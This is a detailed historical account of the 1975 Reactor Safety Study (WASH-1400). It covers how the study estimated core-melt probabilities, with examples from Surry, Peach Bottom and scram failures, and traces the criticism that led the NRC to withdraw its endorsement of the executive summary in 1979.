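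Water pressure drives the rods in this type of reactor, and the water pushed out by the pistons must drain away. Half the rods discharged it into the same pipe and tank. Something probably blocked the flow there, although investigators never proved it. If each rod had failed independently once in 100 attempts, the chance of 76 failing together would have been about 1 in 10⁹⁹.

General Electric had covered this discharge system in its study. It had concluded that the electrical parts, not the mechanical ones, limited the scram system's reliability, and it told the regulators in September 1978 that no design changes were necessary. The regulators had also found little to alarm them in the record of rod failures. Both the company and the regulators were thinking of Kahl, but the next common-cause failure came from the plumbing.

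Salem 1 in New Jersey is a different type of reactor, a pressurized water reactor, in which electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Opening either of two circuit breakers cuts the current and lets the rods fall. On 25 February 1983 an automatic signal reached both breakers, but neither opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later. The next day inspectors discovered that the same failure had occurred unnoticed on 22 February. Poor maintenance had let the lubricating oil in both breakers turn sticky.

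The events at Salem are evidence against the argument, made by all four American reactor makers, that a failed scram was not a credible event. They don't test General Electric's figure, because the company did not make that kind of reactor.

A rough count of shutdown failures provides a check on the rival estimates. At ten upsets per reactor per year, the staff's 700 reactor-years represent 7,000 demands on the shutdown system. About 70 American reactors, each scramming eight times a year, add nearly 3,000 more between 1978 and early 1983. In those roughly 10,000 demands, the system failed at least in part at three plants, Kahl, Browns Ferry and Salem, which gives a rate of about 1 in 3,000. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 12,000. Epler's 1 in 1,000 was therefore slightly pessimistic, and the staff's 1978 median is within the range. General Electric's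 first figure was too low by a factor of more than 100 billion.

This count makes the industry's record look worse than it was, because none of the three failures damaged a core. At Kahl a test found the fault, at Browns Ferry 109 rods went in at the first attempt, and at Salem the manual control worked. According to the staff's 1978 report, inserting about half the rods would almost certainly keep the pressure within limits, depending on their position in the core. A complete failure during a severe upset is rarer than 1 in 3,000, but there is too little experience to say by how much.

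### Why the AEC wanted a full study

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that a containment building would hold the radioactivity from even the worst accident. Its reviewers then realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the building. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that the nuclear establishment then had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too improbable to matter. To make that argument, the establishment needed a probability that outsiders would believe.

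Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for its unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. A 1970 law required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC left the worst accidents out of these statements because it judged their probability to be 10⁻⁸. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify that figure, and in 1971 a federal court ordered it to consider a broader range of hazards. Members of Congress and the White House were proposing to break up the AEC.

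The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the study, and in March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hanauer was interested but asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Others at the agency were more concerned with the study's effect on nuclear power. The general manager hoped it would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," and did not want Rasmussen to calculate deaths until he had shown that accidents were improbable.

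Ramey gave way in May 1973. The AEC had decided to release the old update after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it, so its estimate of 45,000 deaths was about to become public. Rasmussen also brought the commissioners' meeting a rough estimate that the probability of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million, the figure the commissioners had expected. He had based it on the chance of a reactor vessel bursting and had not yet done much of the fault-tree analysis the AEC had hired him to do.

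## How WASH-1400 calculated the odds of a core melt

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the following year, and put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at about 1 in 3 million.

About 60 people worked on the study for three years from the summer of 1972, and it cost about $4 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Rasmussen directed it and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. About ten of the staff were AEC employees, and the others came from national laboratories, universities and companies such as Boeing. The team published a draft in August 1974, received about 90 letters of comment, and finished in October 1975. By then the NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The NRC regards the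 study as the first full-scope use of PRA.

The team analysed Surry 1, a pressurized water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania. These were the largest reactors of each type about to start operating. The team then applied the results to the first 100 large American reactors. They expected this to overstate the risk, because about two-thirds of the 100 would be newer than the two they had studied.

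The AEC's instructions of August 1972 warned that current knowledge "probably will not permit a complete analysis" of rare accidents. The team became more confident as they worked. They argued that a risk assessment could tolerate errors of a factor of ten or more, since its purpose was to estimate roughly how large the danger was, not to compare two similar designs.

### From an initial fault to a failed safety system

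Most of a nuclear plant's radioactivity is inside the fuel in the reactor core, and large amounts can escape only if the fuel melts. Fuel melts when it produces more heat than the cooling system removes. It keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, as its radioactive atoms decay, so cooling has to continue. The analysts therefore narrowed their search to two kinds of initial fault: a break through which the reactor loses its cooling water, and any other fault that requires the reactor to shut down, which WASH-1400 called a transient.

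The team drew event trees from these initial faults. After a large pipe break, for example, the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that wash radioactivity out of the air, and the containment building. Each can work or fail, which gives 16 combinations, but about half are impossible because a power failure also disables the other systems. Together, the trees produced about 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt. The analysts counted a partly working safety system as failed and a partly melted core as fully melted, which made the results more pessimistic.

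WASH-1400 used fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system would fail. A typical tree listed about 300 basic causes, down to individual relays and gaskets, and contained some 30,000 combinations of failures that would disable the system. A computer added up the probabilities of these combinations.

American commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to show how often each kind of part fails. The team therefore took most of its failure rates from other industries, including coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. Reliability specialists raised the rates and widened the uncertainty bands for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam during an accident.

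People were often less reliable than the equipment. The team estimated that, in some circumstances, an operator would fail to open a manual valve one time in 100, while a fault in the valve would leave it closed one time in 10,000. An hour of maintenance a week makes a part unavailable 0.6% of the time. In the low-pressure system that injects emergency cooling water at Surry, human error accounted for 60% of the failure probability, testing and maintenance for 23%, and hardware for 16%.

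Earlier analysts had often included only hardware in their fault trees and calculated system failure probabilities of 1 in 100 million or lower. Rasmussen's team generally got between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and reported that these figures closely matched experience where there was any. The probability of a failed scram was disputed. The team estimated it at about 1 in 25,000 per demand for Surry, close to the regulators' estimates for American reactors and far above General Electric's early claim.

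### A power cut at Surry

One of the study's sequences begins when the plant loses electricity from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but the normal system for removing its heat stops working because it needs that electricity. A core melt then requires two more failures:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | 0.2 per reactor-year |
| The auxiliary feedwater system, a backup that cools the reactor, also fails | 0.00015 |
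| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour | 0.2 |

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

This is about 1 in 170,000 per reactor-year. The first and third figures came from experience, because grid failures are common enough to count. The second came from a fault tree.

The analysts could not treat each step as independent, because the backup was more likely to fail when the grid was down. With the grid working, the backup would fail only 4 times in 100,000. Without the grid, its electric pumps depended on emergency diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one of these generators, which could serve only one reactor at a time, so the other lost power to part of its backup. If the analysts had used the 4-in-100,000 figure, they would have put the probability of this sequence at 1 in 625,000, nearly four times too low by their own model.

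WASH-1400 then estimated what would happen after the core melted. About half the time, power returns between one and three hours after the failure, early enough for sprays and other systems inside the containment building to remove much of the radioactivity. In the other half, which has a probability of about 3 in a million per reactor-year, those systems stay off. The team gave the building a 60% chance of bursting from the pressure in that case, so the probability of this outcome, one of the largest releases, is about 2 in a million per reactor-year. They gave the molten core about a 20% chance of instead melting through the floor into the soil, which would trap most of the radioactivity.

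### From a melted core to deaths and costs

Calculating the release for all 1,000 sequences would have taken too much work, so the team ran 38 representative cases for Surry and 23 for Peach Bottom. They sorted the results into nine release categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom. Half of the core's caesium escapes in the category that includes the burst building after a power cut, compared with only about 0.001% when the core melts through the floor and the containment systems have worked. To allow for sorting errors, the analysts gave each sequence a 10% chance of belonging in each neighbouring category.

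The harm then depended on the weather and on how many people lived downwind. The team used a year of hourly weather records from each of six typical sites, and census figures for the 68 sites where the 100 reactors stood or would stand. They assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would leave, at speeds based on evacuations from floods, chemical spills and other emergencies. They used a computer to calculate the harm for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

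For each combination, the program estimated radiation doses and their effects. Within a year, a dose of 510 rads would kill half of the people who received it, and 320 rads would kill 1 in 10,000. For smaller doses spread over many people, the program predicted later cancers. It also added up the costs of evacuation, cleaning, lost crops and abandoned property, including $17,000 for each person who had to move away permanently.

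The largest accident in the study would cause 3,300 early deaths, at a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year. Such a small number looks like those the AEC's staff had dismissed in the 1960s, but the analysts reached it differently. In rounded figures, for an accident that starts with a small leak at Surry:

- The leak occurs: 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year
- A safety system fails: 1 in 100
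- The containment fails in a way that releases a great deal: 1 in 10
- The weather is bad: 1 in 10
- The wind blows towards a densely populated area: 1 in 100

The product is 1 in a billion. The team pointed out that the safety system contributes only a factor of 100, so even if it always failed, the result would rise only to 1 in 10 million. This is a good defence against errors in the fault trees, but it doesn't help with an accident that the event trees omit, or with a single cause that both breaks the pipe and disables the safety system.

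### The lognormal assumption

Critics later attacked two of the study's technical choices. The first was how the analysts described their uncertainty about failure rates. They gave each rate a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. In most cases they thought the highest plausible rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest.

Suppose a valve's median failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and its 90% band extends a factor of ten either side, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Under the lognormal curve, there is then only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the true figure is more than 100 times the median. An analyst who chooses the curve and the band therefore also decides how likely the true figure is to be far above the median, although there may be no data on that.

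The team combined these distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each part from its distribution, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times to see how much the result varied. The resulting band tends to be narrower than a reader might expect. Suppose a system fails only when three parts fail, and each part's rate is uncertain by a factor of 3. If all three rates were at their upper limits, the system's failure probability would be 27 times higher. The simulation gives a 90% band of only a factor of 6.7, because three independent errors are seldom all large and in the same direction. But if the analyst took all three rates from the same unsuitable industry, the errors would probably be in the same direction.

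WASH-1400 reported that the exact shape of the curves had little effect on calculated system failures, given how wide the bands were. Because the test covered only calculated failures, it could not show whether the bands were wide enough.

### The square-root rule

The second choice concerned systems that are likely to fail together for reasons nobody can calculate. For these, the analysts worked out the probability of a joint failure twice, once as if the systems were independent and once as if they always failed together. They then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two figures:

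P(both fail) ≈ √(P if independent × P if fully dependent)

The main report uses this rule for earthquakes. The team assumed that a core would melt if an earthquake disabled two safety systems. For shaking at the level the reactors were designed to withstand (0.2g, or a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), each system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Both would fail once in a million such earthquakes if they were independent, and once in 1,000 if they were fully dependent. The square root of 0.000001 × 0.001 is about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000. The same calculation for stronger shaking gives:

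| Shaking | Each system fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, by the rule | Implied chance that the second fails if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2g | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 0.5g | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 350 | 14% |
| 1.0g | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 32 | 32% |

The rule gives a much more cautious answer than simple multiplication. In the 0.2g case it agrees fairly well with the later pump data, in which a few per cent of failures had a shared cause. But the last column depends only on how reliable each system is, so two systems bolted to the same weak wall would get the same answer as two in separate buildings if their individual failure probabilities matched. The analysts acknowledged how little they knew by giving the 0.2g result an uncertainty factor of 30, which covers the range from full independence to full dependence.

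Here the choice made little difference to the total. The team estimated the chance of an earthquake causing a core melt at about 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. For reactors on firm ground, assuming full dependence would have raised the calculated figure from 6 in 100 million to about 3 in 10 million, still under 1% of the risk from all causes. The low result depended much more on the estimates of how rare strong earthquakes are and how well the equipment would survive them.

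For most other shared causes, the team relied on detailed trees. They concluded that the most important accidents usually needed only one safety system to fail, and that a single fault or human error could often disable it, so a hidden link between two systems would add little to the risk of such an accident. This argument is sound for the sequences the team had identified as important, but a hidden link could also make one of the sequences they had set aside important.

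### The results

Adding up the release categories that involve a melted core gives about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year for Surry and 1 in 34,000 for Peach Bottom. The United States had about twice as many pressurized water reactors as boiling water reactors. Weighting the two results by that ratio gives 1 in 20,000.

Small leaks were the largest contributor at Surry:

| Initial fault | Estimated frequency per reactor-year | Resulting core melts at Surry, per reactor-year |
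|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 5 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Leak through a hole of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Leak through a hole of 2 to 6 inches | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Leak through a hole of more than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Reactor vessel bursts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

A small leak was ten times as likely as a large one, but the pumps that had to respond to it were hardly more reliable than those for a large leak. Human error was one of the main ways a leak could lead to a melt. After the first supply of emergency water ran out, operators had to reset the system to recirculate water from the containment floor, and they might do it incorrectly.

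At Peach Bottom, transients caused nearly all the risk. The reactor would need to shut down about ten times a year, each time with a 1.6 in a million chance that every means of removing the remaining heat would fail. This gives a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per reactor-year. A melt caused by failure to shut down quickly after a transient was almost as likely.

The analysis also found a weakness at Surry. Two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from emergency pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both valves failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment building, disabling part of the emergency cooling and giving the radioactivity a direct way out. One valve could fail without anyone noticing. The team estimated the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per reactor-year, which made it the main source of very large releases. They calculated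 that testing the valves separately every month would make it about 20 times less likely. An operator could use this finding even if the overall figure of 1 in 20,000 was badly wrong.

The total excluded fires, which the team had judged unimportant before an electrical fire badly damaged the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. From a quick analysis of that one fire, they estimated that fires might cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, or 20% of the risk from everything else. They decided this fell within their uncertainty and left the total unchanged. They also left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

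The notes to the study's charts give an uncertainty band of a factor of 5 either way on probabilities and a factor of 4 on the number of early deaths. Applying the first band to the core-melt figure gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The technical tables give a wider band, a factor of ten either way, for the two largest kinds of release at Surry. The study's central figures were mostly medians. If the true rate has a lognormal distribution and the factor-of-5 band covers 90% of it, the average rate of core melts is about 1 in 12,000, compared with a median of 1 in 20,000.

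WASH-1400 cited operating experience as a check on its estimate. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and the study inferred that such accidents happen less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit is nearer 1 in 670. The record was therefore consistent with the study's figure of 1 in 20,000, but also with a rate many times higher, and that figure rested almost entirely on the event trees and fault trees.

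With 1,000 reactors, which some people then expected by 2000, a chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year means one core melt every 20 years on average. At the upper end of the band, it would be one every four years. The executive summary raises the question of 1,000 reactors but gives no number, and calls the multiplication "not a valid calculation" because later reactors would be safer. That was a reasonable expectation, since aircraft and cars had become safer with experience. But the study implied one core melt every 200 years for 100 reactors. For 1,000 reactors to match that rate, they would have to be ten times safer on average than the study estimated, and nobody had yet shown that the new designs were that safe.

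### The executive summary

The 12-page summary concentrates on comparisons. Its charts compare how often 100 reactors would kill a given number of people with how often air crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes and hurricanes would. According to the summary, these other events are about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers. It puts the chance that the reactors would cause 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a million per year, which "coincides with" the chance of a meteor striking an American town or city and killing as many.

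WASH-1400 lists an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The reactor figure is the expected number of early deaths from 100 reactors, 0.003 a year, divided by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor site.

Both comparisons count only people who would die within about a year of the accident. Most of the deaths the study predicted were cancers that would appear 10 to 40 years later. The main report's averages imply that running 100 reactors for a year would cause about 0.07 cancer deaths annually for some 30 years, or about 2 in total, which is roughly 700 times the number of early deaths. For each American, that is an average risk of about 1 in 100 million for each year the reactors run.

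Counting cancer deaths also changes the comparison with meteors. The main report estimates that 100 reactors have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that causes at least 170 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years, or about 5,000 in total. An accident that eventually kills 1,000 people is therefore at least 100 times as likely as the meteor strike.

In a footnote, the authors disclose the omission and explain that they had no data on delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster. This is a fair reason for leaving such deaths out of a chart, but the omission favoured reactors, because few people die of cancer decades after an air crash or a flood. Elsewhere in the summary, they note that 170 extra cancer deaths a year would be hard to detect among the 17,000 normally expected in the exposed population. The figure of 1 in 5 billion and the match with meteors depended on leaving the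 cancers out, but the study's broad conclusion that reactors were comparatively safe did not, since the predicted average risk was far below that from cars even with the cancers included.

The summary also gives less information about uncertainty than the main report. Its text gives 1 in 20,000 without a range, and the uncertainty ranges appear only in small notes under the charts. According to those notes, the probability of the largest natural and industrial disasters on record could be 20 times lower or 5 times higher than shown. The ranges given for reactor disasters that had never happened are therefore no wider than those for recorded hurricanes and explosions. The summary does not mention sabotage, or that the team found the plants' earthquake design deficient in some areas.

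WASH-1400 had a main report of about 200 pages and eleven technical appendices. The fault trees, failure rates and accident sequences were in separate appendices, so a reader who wanted to check one sequence from start to finish had to use several of them. The authors had published this detail so that specialists could review it critically. The summary was much easier for a journalist or a member of Congress to use. It answered questions such as whether a reactor could explode like an atom bomb, and it made comparisons that required no knowledge of probability.

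Some AEC officials had wanted such comparisons from the study, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock. He writes that WASH-1400's summary presented its very low probabilities with "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

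## Critics of WASH-1400 and the withdrawal of 1979

Reviewers of WASH-1400 disagreed about whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. But the study's critics and its main defender in the electricity industry agreed that it had understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC kept the method and supported its wider use.

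### The regulators' comments on the draft

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) reviewed the August 1974 draft of their agency's study and thought its core-melt frequency was "substantially higher than reality". One reason was that the study team had taken its pipe failure rates from refineries, chemical works and ordinary power stations, while nuclear plants follow stricter design rules and inspect their welds more thoroughly. The staff believed the draft overstated the frequency of pipe breaks and leaks by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100. The study team did not accept this, and the final report still put large breaks at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, ten times the staff's figure.

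The staff also objected to the analysis of the two valves at Surry that separated high-pressure water from weaker pipes. The team had no data on valves of this kind failing open, so it used the rate at which they leak, which is much higher. It then assumed that the weaker pipes were certain to burst and the core certain to melt. The final report kept the estimate of 4 in a million per reactor-year.

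Another disagreement concerned human error. Surry's backup feedwater system had three pumps, and operators tested each one monthly. The draft put the chance that they would leave the valves closed at all three at 3 in 100,000. The staff accepted the draft's figure of 1 in 100 for the first pump. They allowed 1 in 10 for the second, because someone who has just made a mistake may repeat it on a similar pump. The third pump ran on steam and had a different test procedure, so they went back to 1 in 100. Like the team, they then multiplied by one-third, because an inspection might catch the error:

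1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/3 ≈ 3 in a million

This is a tenth of the draft's figure. Neither side had counted how often operators repeat such mistakes. The whole difference came from a judgment about how much one error raises the chance of the next.

The staff thought the draft was too optimistic on other points. They warned that such a calculation is "only as good as human imagination has permitted", and listed accidents that the team had left out or dismissed without enough justification. In a boiling water reactor, for example, a support structure stops a control rod from shooting out of the core if the rod's housing breaks. Technicians remove the structure for maintenance and might put it back wrongly or not at all. The staff estimated the chance of the resulting accident at about 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, and thought it could be severe enough to matter even at those odds. A few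 months before the fire at Browns Ferry, they also asked whether a fire in a cable room could disable many systems at once.

The draft also did not fully account for design and manufacturing errors. It allowed that identical parts might all have an unusually high failure rate, but it still assumed that each part failed at random. A manufacturing fault can disable every copy at once, as it did with the relays at Kahl. The staff pointed out that such failures had already happened in scram systems and concluded that these systems were less reliable than the draft implied.

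The draft had no detailed analysis of earthquakes. It argued that an earthquake stronger than the plant's design limit was rare, and that one at the limit would melt the core at most one time in ten. The staff called this treatment "too shallow". They wanted the team to consider stronger earthquakes, and to allow for the possibility that a poorly designed system has an equally poorly designed backup. They estimated that better data on ground movement would raise the calculated probability of damaging shaking about fivefold. The final report included stronger earthquakes but still concluded that they contributed almost nothing to the risk.

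The staff also found that the team had stated how uncertain its final results were without calculating it. When the team changed one assumption at a time, the predicted harm changed by no more than a factor of three, but the staff noted that several errors in the same direction could together change it by more. They thought that, with proper allowance for uncertainty, the range for reactor accidents might overlap the estimates for some of the rarer disasters the study compared them with.

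Even so, the staff agreed with the study that the risk from reactors was very low and smaller than most other risks. Their agreement is weak support, because they worked for the agency that had commissioned the study. Their detailed objections are more useful, because some implied that the study's risk estimates were too high and others that they were too low, and many included a calculation that others could check.

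### The physicists and the delayed deaths

In April 1975 the American Physical Society released a year-long study of reactor safety by twelve physicists, chemists and engineers, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*, which reprinted the summary, the group lacked the resources to evaluate WASH-1400's probabilities independently. Its report therefore neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 1 in 20,000. The members did say that, based on their experience with problems involving very low probabilities, they had no confidence in the absolute values in the draft of WASH-1400. They also found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents.

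The group recalculated the long-term harm from an accident, using the same releases of radioactivity as the draft and the same basic references on the effects of radiation. It estimated substantially greater harm than the draft did, particularly from contaminated land and delayed cancers. The cancers were among people living on land that was contaminated, but not badly enough that they would leave under the draft's assumptions. The group did not separately study early deaths.

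The regulatory staff had also questioned the estimate of cancer deaths. The draft assumed 100 deaths per million person-rem, a unit for the sum of the doses received by a population. The staff noted that the study's main source, a 1972 National Academy of Sciences report, could also support a value twice as high. Using the higher value would double the deaths per unit of dose, and including people on lightly contaminated land would increase the total dose, so the effects of the two changes on the death toll would multiply.

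The study team was already considering substantial revisions when the physicists reported. Reviewers later credited the final version with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers, genetic defects and land contamination. But the executive summary still left delayed cancers out of its comparisons of deaths.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, attacked the final report in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which was about 200 pages long and written by 13 people. The Union objected, among other things, to the report's treatment of quality assurance, the checks that are supposed to catch errors in design and construction.

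Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Union, appeared in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He said the uncertainties were too large to rule out the possibility that reactors were "genuinely unsafe", though he admitted that this could not be proved and might not be true. He wanted the NRC to review every operating reactor and shut some down. He also said that the AEC had badly needed a report declaring reactors safe, but he did not accuse Rasmussen's team of dishonesty.

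### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, asked the agency to have the study reviewed. He worried that supporters of nuclear power were using it to help pass a law that limited what companies would pay after an accident. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, again under Lewis. They included Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University. Lewis, von Hippel and Robert Budnitz had all served in the Physical Society's group, so the two reviews were not fully independent.

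The reviewers published their findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They considered fault trees and event trees a sound method and WASH-1400 a substantial advance. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They thought its factor of 5 either way was too small, but did not have time to calculate a better figure.

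The reviewers could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the risk, because they found errors in both directions and had no way to compare their sizes. The study team had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, and it had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators at Browns Ferry had done. Both choices raised the risk estimate. The team's handling of common-cause failures probably lowered it, as did any accidents the team had missed.

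#### The control rods

The reviewers' harshest criticism was of the square-root rule for joint failures, which the team had applied to three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor. One rod failed to go in about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). For the high figure, the team assumed that when one rod failed, the others failed with it 1% of the time, which gives one in a million (10⁻⁶). The rule then gives one in a billion:

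√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought that the low figure was absurdly low and that nothing showed the truth was midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The rule also hid the uncertainty, because the team carried forward a single number even though the limits it had set were a million times apart.

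Part of the NRC's staff kept defending this calculation, and the reviewers thought those staff members had developed a "siege mentality". But the rule was no more important to the study's conclusions than many other steps, and it drew so much attention mainly because it was mathematically clear enough to argue about. For the whole scram system in a boiling water reactor, the reviewers preferred an estimate based on the failure at Kahl. That estimate was about one failure in 17,000 demands, only four to five times the study's figure.

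#### Thin data and unlike reactors

Much of the error in the uncertainty bands came from less conspicuous steps. In some cases the team had drawn a probability curve from only a few data points. To estimate whether the Browns Ferry fire could have melted the core, for example, it needed to know how long certain valves would keep working. It assumed that the failure times followed an exponential curve and fitted the curve to a single observed failure. The team also used an exponential curve for repair times, which the reviewers thought extremely dubious because such a curve allows a repair to take no time at all, even though every repair takes some minimum time.

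The team had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Peach Bottom had a device that automatically stopped its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. For this kind of accident, the difference between two plants could be larger than the study's uncertainty factor of 5.

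The team did not always carry the errors it estimated through to the result. It omitted the uncertainty about the control rods, some of the ways the containment building could fail, and the effects of radiation on people. The uncertainty about radiation's effects was considerable. The study put the dose that kills half of those exposed at 510 rads, assuming careful hospital treatment. Experts consulted by the reviewers gave values from 400 rads, which would double the number of early deaths, to 600 rads, which would halve it. With only minimal treatment, there would be about three times as many early deaths. The reviewers thought it likely that doctors across the country would mobilise but noted that nobody had shown, or even planned well, how they would treat so many people.

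The reviewers rejected or played down some popular criticisms. They agreed that many of the data did not fit a lognormal curve well, but thought the choice of curve would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They also defended the use of expert judgment, pointing out that betting odds at racetracks are only opinions and yet agree closely with results over time. This comparison supports judgment where people see many outcomes and can learn from them. The reviewers recognised this limit and advised extra caution about events with no record, such as a reactor vessel bursting.

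The regulatory staff had complained that reporting medians instead of means made the risk look about half as large. Lewis and colleagues replied that either is acceptable if the reader knows which it is, but criticised the study for not making clear enough which it had used. The study team had also added 10% of each release category's probability to its neighbours. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong", although it raised the estimated risk, and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

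#### Accidents that the study might have missed

After reading the critics' comments, the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed. They noted that an event tree with two branches, for a fire or no fire, describes fires poorly, because a fire can be small or large and people may put it out early or late.

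The group's members disagreed about how much risk might come from accidents the study had missed. In the three years since the final report, nobody had identified a new accident sequence that would double or triple the risk. Some members concluded that the missing accidents might multiply it by a small number at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

In a dissenting footnote, von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which by the 3/*n* rule shows only that the chance was below about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. WASH-1400's figure is 200 times lower, and that difference depends entirely on the analysis, including the assumption that the analysts had found all the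 important accidents.

#### Peer review and the summary

Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable". A reader could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end, or tell which numbers were measurements and which were opinions. This made peer review difficult, and Lewis's group considered peer review the only real way to check the quality of such a large work. The WASH-1400 team had ignored or evaded some good comments. But Lewis's group put some of the blame on the public debate, in which people called anyone who wrote in a "peer", whether or not they knew the subject or had found an error.

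Lewis's review group judged the executive summary a poor description of the report. It did not give the full consequences of an accident and did not stress how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been presented as part of the study.

WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, transients and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers also criticised the NRC for giving them too little priority in its research and regulation. This finding did not depend on the disputed total, since small leaks would contribute the same share of the risk even if every probability in the study were ten times too low.

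### The industry's reply

EPRI had published its own reviews of WASH-1400, and it later compared them with the Lewis report. It agreed with the Lewis group on most questions, but disagreed about scram failures and about whether the study's results were too high or too low. According to EPRI, the study could have understated the risk by a factor of less than 4, but its mean was most likely 12 times too high, and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

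If EPRI's factors apply to the study's implied average of about 1 core melt in 12,000 reactor-years, the true rate was probably about 1 in 140,000, and at worst about 1 in 3,000. If the factor of 13 applies to the ratio between the top and bottom of the band, the study should have claimed to be accurate to within a factor of about 18 either way, instead of 5.

EPRI worked for the electricity companies, which wanted to hear that the risk was lower. But the AEC's regulatory staff had also thought the core-melt rate was too high, and had given specific reasons. EPRI's judgment of the error bars is even more persuasive, because it did not help the industry's case. Its claim that the study could not be optimistic by more than a factor of 4 is harder to accept, because it requires confidence that the team had missed no major kind of accident. The Lewis group, which included an EPRI member, could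 not agree on that.

Lewis said on television that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. So by 1979 the main argument was about what to do with a risk estimate that might be ten or more times too high or too low.

### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

When it released the final report in October 1975, the NRC had called it "a soundly based and impressive work". Its press release repeated the summary's comparisons, including the figure of 1 in 5 billion a year for a person living near a plant. On 18 January 1979 the commission changed its position. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent the new policy statement to Congress with detailed instructions to the staff:

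| Part of WASH-1400 | The NRC's position from January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" |
| Estimate of the overall risk of an accident | Did not regard it as reliable |
| Probabilities of particular events | Staff could use them to compare designs or rules, but not as the main basis for a decision |
| Model of deaths and damage | Staff could not base the licensing of a particular site on it until someone had improved and tested it |
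| Fault trees and event trees | Supported wider use in regulation, where the data were good enough |

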